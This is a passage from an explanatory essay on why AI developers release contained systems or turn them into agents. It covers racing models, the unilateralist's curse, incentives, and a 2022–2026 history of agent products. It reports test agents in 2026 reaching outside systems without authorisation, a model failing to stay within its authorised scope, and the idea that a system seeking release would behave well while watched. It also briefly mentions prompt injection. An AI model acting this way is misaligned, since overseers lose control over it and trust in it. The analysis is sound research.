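Real developers' decisions are correlated. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers, answer to some of the same governments and watch what their competitors do. In the extreme case, all ten make the same decision. If each has a 5% chance of releasing its system, the chance of any release is then also 5%, instead of the 40% it would be if they decided independently. But any release would involve all ten systems, so the expected number of released systems is still 0.5.

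In a less extreme example, there is a 10% chance of a race. Each developer has a 41% chance of releasing its system if the race happens and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The average is still 5% per developer, but the risk of at least one release falls from 40% to 19%. Most of the remaining danger comes from the race, in which about four of the ten systems would be released. Preventing the race would therefore do more good than persuading developers to be slightly more careful in calm conditions.

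If one developer makes a fortune by releasing an agent, its competitors also have a stronger reason to release their own. This increases the number of later releases but doesn't affect the chance of a first one. The effect is strongest if the first system released is harmless, because competitors may take its record as evidence that theirs will be harmless too.

Technical failures can also be linked. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest developing ready-made containment software that is cheap and easy to use, so that even projects that had not planned for security might adopt it, but they warn that it could give developers a false sense of security. If all ten developers used one package that could fail only through a hidden flaw, a 2% chance of that flaw would mean a 2% chance of any failure. With ten separate packages, each with a 2% chance of failure, the chance that at least one would fail is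 about 18%. The shared package is less likely to let any system out, but its failure could let out all ten. Which is better depends on whether people could cope with one uncontained system but not with ten.

### When the most optimistic developer decides for everyone

Developers may disagree about release even if they all want what is best for humanity. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg studied such disagreements in a 2016 paper and called the result the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each member of a group can alone take an action that affects everyone. If each member acts on their own judgement, the one with the most favourable view of the action decides for all of them.

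Suppose that releasing a certain system would do harm, with a value of −1 on some scale. Ten well-meaning developers estimate this value independently. Their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each would release the system if its own estimate was above zero. A single developer would make this mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one makes it is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten, because the highest estimate determines whether the system is released. If the ten instead averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would release the system less than once in a thousand cases.

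The curse explains why the release probability in the model can be high even if most developers are cautious and sensible. Surveys of what a typical developer thinks would give little reassurance, because the typical developer does not make the decision. Adding another careful developer can also increase the danger, because even a newcomer as competent as the others brings one more estimate that could be too optimistic.

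The calculation assumes that the developers' errors are unrelated. If all ten relied on the same faulty safety test, they would tend to be wrong together. If their errors were identical, the chance of any release would fall from 82% to 16%, but averaging their estimates would no longer help, because every estimate would contain the same error.

A developer that knows about the curse can partly correct for it. If it is about to release a system while nine equally well-informed developers are holding back, it should take their restraint as evidence that its estimate is too high. This helps only if the others are holding back because they think release is dangerous, not because their systems are unfinished.

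The curse closely fits only one reason on Sotala's list, confidence in the system's safety. A company may know that its rivals are right about the danger and still release its system because it expects to lose its business to them if it waits. A terrorist may want to cause the harm. Better information would not change either decision, so the chance of release also depends on what developers stand to gain.

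## Why developers release AI systems or turn them into agents

A developer that keeps its system contained can sell only advice. If it releases the system, or connects an oracle's answers to machinery, it can sell finished work, which most customers would rather have. A factory owner who wants a lower energy bill, for example, would still have to carry out an oracle's recommendations. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them, so it makes business sense.

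Profit is only one of the motives on Sotala's list, and some of the others would remain even if release lost money.

### Profit and competition

Companies automate a task when a machine does it more cheaply, faster or with fewer mistakes than a person. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect general AI to strengthen this incentive. A narrow system often needs a major redesign for each new task, so keeping human workers may be cheaper. A general system that could learn a new job with little redesign would avoid most of that cost.

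Sotala points out that an AI in charge of a company could think faster than its directors, take in more information and avoid office politics. If one company gained an advantage this way, its competitors would have to follow or lose business, and each would want its system to be more autonomous than the others'. He expects this pressure to begin with narrow systems and intensify as they become more general. Companies may therefore release a general AI gradually, without a board ever making a single decision to do so.

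Trading firms already let software place orders without a person's approval. A price difference between two exchanges may last only a few thousandths of a second, so a firm that waited for a person to approve each order would never profit from it. In 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, cost it $440 million in about 45 minutes. Having a person approve every order would probably have stopped the losses early, but the firm could not have done business that way.

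Sotala suggests that the risk of a malfunction will make established companies cautious, while startups will accept that risk to overtake them. Knight does not fit this distinction well, because it was one of the largest share traders in the United States and took the risk even though its own shareholders would bear most of the loss.

### Military speed

A person is "in the loop" if a weapon can't fire until they give the order, and "on the loop" if the weapon acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. Sotala cites a report that the US military eventually wants to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Some defences against incoming missiles are already close to this, because their operators have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. These defences are much simpler than the agents that worry Sotala, since they follow preprogrammed steps in a structured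 setting, but they show that a veto is of little use to someone who has no time to think.

In a reply to Steve Byrnes, Sotala summarised three more specific reasons for military autonomy from a 2016 paper by Sparrow. A remotely piloted drone needs a constant communications link, which uses scarce satellite capacity and which an enemy can jam. Air combat is approaching the limits of human reaction time. Drone operators are expensive to train and pay, and routine flights are so monotonous that bored operators cause accidents.

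Better-trained operators would help prevent drone accidents, but drones would still depend on a communications link. A submarine drone has to stay silent before and during combat, so its navy must either let it act alone or not use it.

But strong incentives don't guarantee quick results. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that in 2000 the US Congress told the armed forces to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The army missed the second target by a wide margin. An unmanned vehicle can also have a remote driver, so even a fleet that met the targets might still have relied on human operators.

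### Confidence, conscience, crime and desperation

A developer may release its system because it believes that doing so is safe. According to Sotala, researchers may think the system is too weak to do much harm, or they may think it is powerful but has good values. The first belief can go out of date, because a laboratory may connect a weak system to the internet and then upgrade it every few months without reconsidering the original decision. The second is hard to test, because a system whose goal was to be released would also behave well while people were watching. Sotala allows that a confident developer may be right, in which case the release does no harm.

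Other developers might think it wrong to confine a mind. Sotala imagines a designer who knows that a system has nothing like the ability to suffer, but comes to see it as a child who deserves to act for itself. Eric Drexler, whose early views on confinement Vinge disputed, holds in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that some possible AI systems would be persons and that people should treat them as such. He thinks strong security could let them live alongside humans under the same laws. He also argues that a system can solve difficult problems without being a mind, so a developer that wanted only the solutions could avoid the dilemma.

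A gang that runs online fraud could let an agent choose the victims, write the messages and move the money. Approving each message would take up its members' time and leave more evidence against them. The gang would not expect to pay for any damage the agent did elsewhere, and a terrorist group might want to cause such damage. Few criminal or terrorist groups could build an advanced system themselves, so these motives matter mainly if they can steal, rent or download one.

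Releasing an AI can be rational for a desperate person even if they fully understand the danger. Sotala takes this point from James Miller, who observed in 2012 that someone close to death might free a risky AI if they cared mostly about their own survival. Suppose a dying man has a 1% chance of living another year and controls an AI that, if released, has a 20% chance of curing him and a 30% chance of killing everyone. Releasing it makes him 20 times more likely to survive, while everyone else gains nothing and faces a 30% chance of death. The leaders of a country that is losing a war could reason the same way, and the threat of punishment would hardly deter people who already expect to die.

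### Why agents may outperform tools

These motives are stronger if agents can do much that tools cannot. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they can, because an agent does not have to wait for a person to act on its conclusions, and because the ability to choose actions also makes a system better at learning and reasoning.

The argument about waiting uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, then even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. In general, if people take up a share h of the time and the machine's part becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

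1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

As AI gets better, companies gain more by dispensing with human review. Suppose a program takes nine hours to draft a contract and a lawyer takes one hour to check it. A program 100 times faster would finish the draft in about five minutes, but the whole job would still take an hour and five minutes, so it would be only about nine times faster. Skipping the lawyer's check would save a tenth of the total time with the original program and more than nine-tenths with the faster one.

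Gwern adds that human involvement can make results worse as well as slower. In advanced chess, where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess players could see when they had become a hindrance because each game ends quickly with a clear result. A company that stopped reviewing its AI's ten-year plans would take much longer to find out whether stopping was a mistake.

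On intelligence, Gwern argues that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose only to communicate. Given enough data to learn when acting helps, it should therefore perform at least as well as a tool. He then describes choices that improve a system's performance. While answering a question, the system can concentrate on the most relevant parts of the input and spend longer on the difficult parts. During training, it can pick the examples it will learn most from. It can also help to design its successor or run experiments in the outside world.

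The gains from choosing data can be very large. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 doses of a drug, in order of strength, and wants to find the weakest one that works. If it halves the range with each test, as the yes/no questions did with the government's list of plans, it needs about ten tests. If it picks doses at random, it needs about 1,000 to be equally precise. With a robot arm, random movements almost never pick anything up, so a system that learned only from a record of them would see hardly any successes. A system that tries its best guess and adjusts it can improve with every attempt.

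This argument is less damaging to oracles than it first appears, because most of the choices Gwern describes have no direct effect outside the computer, so a contained system could make them too. His example, AlphaGo, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by learning to predict human moves and then playing against itself inside a computer. When an experiment has to be physical, a person can carry out the test that an oracle recommends, as Karnofsky proposed, and the oracle can learn from the same result later. Much of agents' advantage in intelligence is therefore another advantage in speed. Losing this advantage would matter more for a design such as Scientist AI, which deliberately trains each version on a fixed set of data.

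Language models also complicate the argument, because they acquired broad knowledge of the world mostly by predicting existing text. Drexler makes this point in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, a later review of his own report. Gwern drew a more worrying lesson from GPT-3, an early large language model that was surprisingly good at imitating agents although it had only learned to predict text. It seems that a system can learn a great deal without acting, and that what it learns can make it easy to turn into an agent.

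Gwern accepts that laws, unusual circumstances, and fears of rare disasters or widespread failures (such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones) may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### Who pays when a release goes wrong

A developer can profit from a release that is bad for everyone else, because it keeps the earnings and bears only part of the losses. Economists call the part that falls on other people an externality. Suppose a release would earn a developer $10 billion but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. The developer would bear only $100 billion of this, because that is all the company is worth. Its expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it expects to gain $9 billion and releases the system. Society's expected loss is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, which is ten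 times what the release earns.

The developer would hold back only if it put the chance of disaster above 10%. If its earnings were the only benefit, society would want it to hold back at any chance above 0.1%. Customers may benefit too, but even if they gained $40 billion, society's limit would rise only to 0.5%. Between the two limits, the developer would want to go ahead and everyone else would want it to hold back, even if they agreed about the danger. Unlike in the unilateralist's curse, better information about the risk would not end the conflict.

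The same gap discourages spending on safety. Extra testing that cost $2 billion and halved the risk would save society $50 billion in expected losses but the developer only $0.5 billion, so the developer would skip it. Competition raises the risk a developer will accept. If a rival is about to release its own system, and holding back would cost the developer $20 billion in existing business, release is worth $30 billion to the developer in total, and it would accept a risk of up to 30%.

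Financial markets have produced both kinds of loss. Knight's shareholders paid for most of its mistake. But rapid automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in the American stock market. Such a fall affects investors who have never used a trading program. Laws that made developers pay for more of the damage would narrow the gap, though no company could pay $10 trillion.

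### A race in which everyone fears disaster

Developers might take large risks even if a disaster would hurt them as badly as anyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI.

In one model of a race to build AI, each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI succeeds equals the team's safety level; otherwise, it causes a disaster. When the maximum capability is high, differences in capability mostly decide the race. When it is low, a team gains more by reducing safety. Containment would be one of the precautions a team could drop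 to raise its score.

A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. If one team lowers its level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × se/µ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

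s = µ / (en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, s is 1, so there is no risk of disaster. With five teams and the same enmity and µ, s falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. If each knows only its own capability, weak teams reduce safety to compensate. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, a team's safety level is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.25 and accept a 75% chance of disaster if it won.

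If everyone's capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it can maintain a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team and e is the enmity between teams. A narrow lead is therefore very dangerous. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, its rival could overtake it only by abandoning all precautions, which would make disaster certain and gain the rival nothing. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the rival could win with a level just under 0.3, which it would prefer to losing.

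For µ = 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In these examples, more rivals, more enmity and more information each increase the danger. The effect of information gives a specific reason for Bostrom's worry about openness in AI development. It also makes cooperation harder, because sharing work could reduce enmity but also reveal who is ahead. However, Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. When both µ and enmity are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. When µ is high and teams know only their own capabilities,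 adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

All these figures rest on the assumption that cutting safety always helps a team win. In practice, customers may avoid a system that leaks their data or ignores instructions, so some safety work makes a product more competitive. The model also assumes that the first AI built determines the outcome and that the teams can't make a deal. Nobody has measured µ or e for a real race, so the percentages illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts.

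### Drexler's alternative to a general agent

Drexler questions whether a general agent would be much more useful than a large collection of AI systems that each do a limited job. In his model, which he calls comprehensive AI services, one system might translate languages, another design spacecraft and another develop new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could, even at a superintelligent level, without any of them pursuing open-ended goals. An airline that wanted a quieter aircraft could have one service propose designs and others look for flaws, then let its engineers choose.

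Some of these services would be agents, such as the software in a self-driving car, so Drexler's proposal does not limit AI to oracles. It still weakens the commercial case for releasing a system with broad aims and powers.

Drexler answers the argument about speed by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. A system that shoots down missiles has to react faster than any person can, but a government deciding which defences to build, or whether to go to war, usually has longer. Advisory systems could give it several excellent options and let it choose at a human pace, so Drexler finds the arguments for handing over strategic control surprisingly weak. This fits the missile and trading examples, which show why people give up individual decisions but not why they would give up control of an army or a company.

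Drexler writes that advanced services would make general agents easier to build, and that people probably will build them unless someone actively prevents it. He thinks an agent that aims only to make as much money as possible is a particularly difficult case. In his later review, he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable. But he thought language models might have made general agents easier to build, and he called their development likely.

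If Drexler is right about the value of services, fewer developers have a reason to release a general agent. In the earlier model with ten developers and perfect containment, cutting each one's chance of release from 5% to 1% would lower the chance of at least one release from 40% to about 10%. That would still be a serious risk if a single release could cause a catastrophe.

### Byrnes's defence of oracle research

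In the post he has since disowned, Byrnes accepted that agents have an economic advantage but denied that this made research on oracles pointless. He assumed researchers would find a way to build a safe oracle and asked whether competition would make it useless. His main reply was that every safe design has this problem, not just oracles. For example, an agent that avoids side effects gets less done than one that ignores them. However good the safest system is, someone will be tempted to try a more powerful and less safe one, so at some point people have to agree not to try it.

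Byrnes thought developers might as well agree to stop once they had oracles, which could already help them develop new technology and make better decisions. If an oracle was not capable enough, people could ask it how to build a better one or how to design a safe agent. He also thought oracles would make an agreement easier to enforce, because a rule that general AI may only put pixels on a screen is simple and outside auditors might be able to verify compliance. Requiring agents to have a "low impact" would instead lead to endless arguments about how low is low enough.

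His argument shows that oracles are not uniquely vulnerable to competition, but it still matters how much a company could gain by breaking an agreement. Suppose an unrestricted agent would earn a company $10 billion, a safe agent $9.5 billion and an oracle $4 billion. Breaking an agreement to build only safe agents would gain the company $0.5 billion, while breaking an agreement to build only oracles would gain it $6 billion. The oracle agreement would therefore need much stronger enforcement. Byrnes could answer that violations of the oracle agreement would be easier to detect. Which effect is larger depends on how well auditors can see what happens to an oracle's answers after it gives them.

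Deciding which systems the rule covers is also difficult, so the rule is simple only once people have agreed that a system is general. Byrnes wanted to exempt narrow systems, such as ordinary robots, but was unsure where to draw the line. Without an exemption, the rule would ban the software that trades shares and steers cars, which few governments would accept. In the discussion below the post, Sotala argued that a company that had profited from years of upgrades would insist that its next one was still narrow AI, especially if a refusal would benefit its competitors.

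### Where human review is cheap

Keeping people in charge slows some kinds of work much more than others. Suppose an AI system recommends which of several drugs a company should develop, and scientists spend a week checking its reasoning before eight years of trials. The review adds about 0.2% to the total time, and a mistake could waste all of it. Decisions about bridges, power stations and new laws also take far longer to carry out than to review. In such cases, a developer gains little by letting its system act alone.

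Human review becomes expensive when an AI makes many small decisions. If a retailer's AI handles 100,000 refund requests a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, the retailer needs more than 400 full-time reviewers. It could instead let the system settle most requests and have people check only the largest 1%, which would take about four reviewers. The system would be acting as an agent on the rest, but each mistake there would be small and easy to reverse.

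Software development lies in between, because understanding a long program can take nearly as much time as writing it. When people review the work matters more here than how often they review it. A system can write code, test it and correct its errors thousands of times on an isolated computer, and engineers can examine the result before anyone uses it. Drexler proposes a similar arrangement for AI research, in which people guide and monitor the work from outside its fastest loop. This approach works as long as the computer really is isolated and the engineers can understand the result.

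In trading and missile defence, decisions happen too fast for a person to review, but people can still set limits in advance. If Knight's programs had stopped automatically after losing $10 million, they would have shut down in about a minute at the average rate of its losses. A limit like this slows a system very little, so even a firm in a race could adopt it, but it protects only against dangers that someone anticipated.

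## How chatbots became agents between 2022 and 2026

The recent history of chatbots partly tests the prediction that question-answering systems won't remain limited to answering questions. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it could only write text to its user, which made it an oracle. By 2026, ChatGPT and its competitors could browse websites, run programs and make purchases.

### Where the comparison fails

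OpenAI had no policy of containing ChatGPT. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) presented conversation as a useful format that let the model answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes. It did not describe the model's lack of other abilities as a safety measure. The company had already built WebGPT, a language model that searched the web, so it did not object in principle to giving a model a browser. It therefore broke no promise when it later connected ChatGPT to other software.

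ChatGPT was also far from superintelligent. OpenAI warned that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense and might answer a question correctly in one wording but not in another. Early coverage, such as MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is OpenAI’s latest fix for GPT-3* (2022), also noted that it made things up. Developers therefore had little reason to fear giving such a system access to a browser.

ChatGPT's history therefore tests only whether people give an AI the ability to act when this is useful and the danger looks small. This is an easier test for Sotala's argument than the case that worries him most, in which releasing the AI might kill millions of people. But the prediction could still have failed if customers had wanted only advice, or if agents had made too many mistakes to sell.

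### From plugins to personal agents

The main steps were as follows.

| Date | System | Who added the ability to act | Stated reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Nobody | To collect users' feedback on a text-only chatbot |
| 23 March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | OpenAI and partner companies | Users had asked for them |
| 30 March 2023 | Auto-GPT | An outside developer | To pursue long-term goals with little human help |
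| 22 October 2024 | Computer use for Claude | Anthropic trained the skill, and customers supplied the computers | Much modern work happens on computers |
| 2025 | Claude Code and Codex | Anthropic and OpenAI | To write and test software |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | To combine online research with action |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | To write code, run it and correct errors |
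| Early 2026 | OpenClaw | An outside developer and the program's users | To act as a personal assistant |

Less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained that a language model on its own can only "emit text", and that following any instructions in the text requires another process. Plugins supplied that process. A restaurant-booking company, for example, could write a short file describing its service and the requests it accepted. If a user turned on the plugin, ChatGPT received this description with the conversation and could send requests to the service. The first partners included Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable. Plugins only partly turned the chatbot into an agent, because the model acted in response to something the user had just asked for.

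OpenAI gave commercial reasons for adding plugins. It said that users had wanted them since ChatGPT launched, and that letting the system take actions would make it more useful. The company also cited its own working paper, which found that language models with tools would probably have much larger economic effects than models without them.

Some plugins were meant to improve ChatGPT's answers. A browser plugin let it look up recent facts and link to pages where users could check its answers. Even a developer that wanted only a good oracle therefore had a reason to connect it to the outside world. OpenAI tried to limit the connection. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, which OpenAI thought would reduce some risks without eliminating them. Another plugin ran code on an isolated system with no internet access.

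OpenAI's testers found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions or misuse information. The company added protections and gave access to a small group first, which let it correct mistakes before more people were exposed to them. But this limited first release also fits Sotala's expectation that companies would release AI gradually.

### Auto-GPT and the hobbyists

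One week after the plugins announcement, Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, published Auto-GPT, a free program that turned OpenAI's GPT-4 model into an agent. The user entered a goal and up to five sub-goals. The program then prompted GPT-4 for the next step, carried it out using a web browser or files, and included the result in its next prompt. Richards wanted a system that could respond to events and pursue long-term aims without constant human intervention. Auto-GPT soon became the top trending project on the code-sharing website GitHub.

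OpenAI supplied only text, at its usual price, and the rest of the system ran on the user's computer. Nearly the same loop could turn Scientist AI's Predictor into an agent. OpenAI could have looked for the loop's pattern of requests and blocked it, but it had little reason to, since it had just announced plans to let outside developers use plugins in their own applications.

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the technology, describes a similar loop with an extra step, in which the program checks each action the model proposes before carrying it out. This step determines how much people still decide. The program might allow every web search but hold every payment until a person approves it, so two agents with the same model can differ greatly in how freely they act.

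Early versions of Auto-GPT forgot what they had done and repeated tasks endlessly, and each mistake affected the steps that followed. They were also expensive to run. GPT-4 cost at least $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output, where a token is about three-quarters of a word. At those rates, a step with 4,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would cost 15 cents, and a task of 200 steps would cost $30 even if it failed.

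One user gave a version of the program, known as ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted tweets insulting people. The system was too weak for this to be more than a stunt, but it is relevant to the premise about reasons for release, because when anyone can build an agent, the goals agents are given depend on the strangest or most malicious users as well as typical ones.

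### Teaching the model to act

Auto-GPT was a program built around a model that OpenAI sold as a source of text. Anthropic went further in October 2024 by training a model to operate a computer. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a test version for developers that could look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type. The model could in principle use any program made for people, without a special plugin.

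Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes a model that operated a computer by working from a series of screenshots. To press a button, it counted how many pixels to move the cursor across and down. Anthropic trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and the company's researchers were surprised by how quickly it learned to use other software. It still scored only 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer use on which people generally score 70–75%. The next-best system of the same kind scored just under 8%.

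The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on the day Anthropic launched computer use that customers had to provide the computer themselves (*Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, 2024). They sent Anthropic text and screenshots, and their own software carried out the commands that came back. Anthropic therefore sold a model that could produce commands, and each customer turned it into an agent by connecting it to a computer. Canva, DoorDash and Replit were among the first companies to try it, on tasks that could take hundreds of steps.

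Anthropic gave both a commercial and a safety reason for introducing computer use. The commercial reason was that a vast amount of modern work happens on computers. On safety, the company had concluded that this model did not need stricter safeguards than those already in place, but that computer use might add to the risks of a more dangerous future model. It thought it better to introduce the skill early and find the problems while the stakes were low. One problem it expected was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to make the model disobey its user.

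This argument for early release is reasonable if later models will be able to use computers anyway. It does not address whether they should, which is the question that matters to proponents of oracle AI. Early release can make future agents safer, but it may also make a return to oracles less likely, because companies that organise their work around an agent will expect the next model to be an agent too.

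### Coding agents and products that need no conversion

Much of the early growth was in software development. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 67 agents available in 2024. About half had appeared in the second half of that year, and 50 specialised in software engineering or operating computers. Companies had made 49, and universities the other 18. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex followed in 2025. Such programs can edit a user's files and run commands, usually after asking permission for sensitive steps.

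In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which combined an earlier web-browsing agent with a tool for online research. OpenAI provided a virtual computer along with the model, so customers no longer had to supply one or write a program. The agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying for an order. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, observe that people use the same chat window to ask simple questions and to have an agent act independently on websites, so they may not realise when a request will have consequences outside the conversation. Someone who asked ChatGPT about train tickets in 2022 could get only a reply, but by late 2025 a similar request might end with the agent at a checkout page.

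OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and called it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". A developer whose agents help build its next model has a reason to use them even if it never sells them.

Around the same time, a program called OpenClaw became popular. Like Auto-GPT, it came from an outside developer, and people ran it on their own machines. Staufer and colleagues suggest that it helped raise attention to AI agents, and concern about them, to new levels. Three years after Auto-GPT, outsiders were still turning language models into agents, but they now had much more capable models.

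### How widely people use agents

The latest edition of the AI Agent Index covers 30 agents that were available at the end of 2025. To be included, an agent had to handle general tasks, be able to change things on a computer as well as talk, and either be widely used or come from a major developer. In 2024 or 2025, developers released 24 of the 30 or gave them major new abilities to act. The index is shorter than the 2024 edition because Staufer and colleagues used narrower criteria and studied each system in more depth.

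They rated autonomy on a scale from L1, where the user makes the decisions, to L5, where the user only watches. Ordinary chat assistants ranged from L1 to L3. Browser agents reached L4 or L5, and two of the five gave users no way to intervene during a task. Business software was often at the low end of the scale during setup and at the high end once it was running. For example, a manager might approve every rule while setting up an agent to answer customers' emails, and the agent would then act on each new email without asking anyone.

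Few of these products resemble the contained systems in the debate about oracles. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of an isolated computing environment for only nine of the 30. Four could run on their own but had no documented way for users to stop them. These figures cover only what developers had made public, so some agents may have undisclosed protections.

Nearly all the agents rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each of these companies could therefore limit what many agents do by changing one model, and a flaw in one model could affect many products at once. Connecting models to new tools has also become easier. OpenAI predicted in 2023 that an open standard for this would emerge, and 20 of the 30 agents now support one, the Model Context Protocol.

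*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of the respondents from companies with revenues above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, rather than only trying them out, up from 27% a year earlier. This group had 595 respondents, so sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way, and the increase is probably real. The share for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

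Agents have not replaced chatbots. In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the business, compared with about 20% for agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes agent use as being at an early stage, although 88% of surveyed organisations use some form of AI. Many people evidently still find a system that gives advice useful, so there may be a market for oracles. But Sotala's argument requires only that some developers and customers prefer agents.

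The survey also gives little evidence that AI has made companies more profitable. The share of respondents who reported any effect on their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37%, even as large companies expanded their use of agents. Companies may be adopting agents because they expect profits later or fear falling behind, and either motive is enough to create competitive pressure. However, the survey did not measure how often a person approves what an agent does, so a company that counts as scaling agents may still have people review every important decision its agents make.

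### What developers have held back

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached outside organisations' systems without authorisation, and both companies then paused some of their work.

The pauses were mostly short. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped one type of training for two weeks, the type that prepares its latest models for public use. OpenAI wrote in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it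 was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Developers also restricted some finished models. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 but continued to build stronger models. In June, the company warned in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

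OpenAI limited what most users can do with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest risk level on its own scale. It confirmed that classification on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, less than four weeks after the warning. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI plans to expand access and loosen the limits over time.

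With these restrictions, the companies limited who could use a model or what it would help with. Both measures may prevent serious misuse, but neither contains the model or makes it an oracle. A customer with access to Mythos Preview could still use it as an agent, and GPT-6 Astra can still act for its users on most subjects.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that developers can resist the pressure to release agents. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Proponents of containment worry about how a system behaves when it acts, and OpenAI held back a product it had expected to sell because of this kind of problem. As of 7 October, the delay was too recent to show whether OpenAI would wait for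 a solution or release the model with the problem only partly fixed.

OpenAI's competitors imposed some limits but did not pause when OpenAI did. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's broader pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Companies seem to have adopted restricted access, which lets them keep selling to some customers, more readily than pauses.

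### Which premises the record supports

The record supports the premise that some developers will have reasons to release their systems, at least when they think the danger is modest. Users asked for plugins, Richards wanted a program that needed less supervision, and Anthropic thought early release would be good for safety, so release did not require desperation or malice. No leading developer has kept its chatbots text-only as a matter of policy. The record also gives some support to the premise that several developers will have comparable systems, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all supply models for agents, and Chinese companies run their own. It does not show how quickly one developer catches up with another.

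People have used agents widely since 2023 without a catastrophe, so the evidence does not support the premise that one released system may be enough to cause one. But this record is weak evidence about a system that could design a pathogen, because an agent that gets stuck in a loop could not have caused a catastrophe.

The incidents of 2026 complicate Sotala's complaint that researchers focus too much on containment. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had decided to let those agents into outside systems, so in the earlier model of ten developers, the incidents count as containment failures rather than deliberate releases. Better engineering would therefore have helped, even though the same companies were choosing to sell agents.

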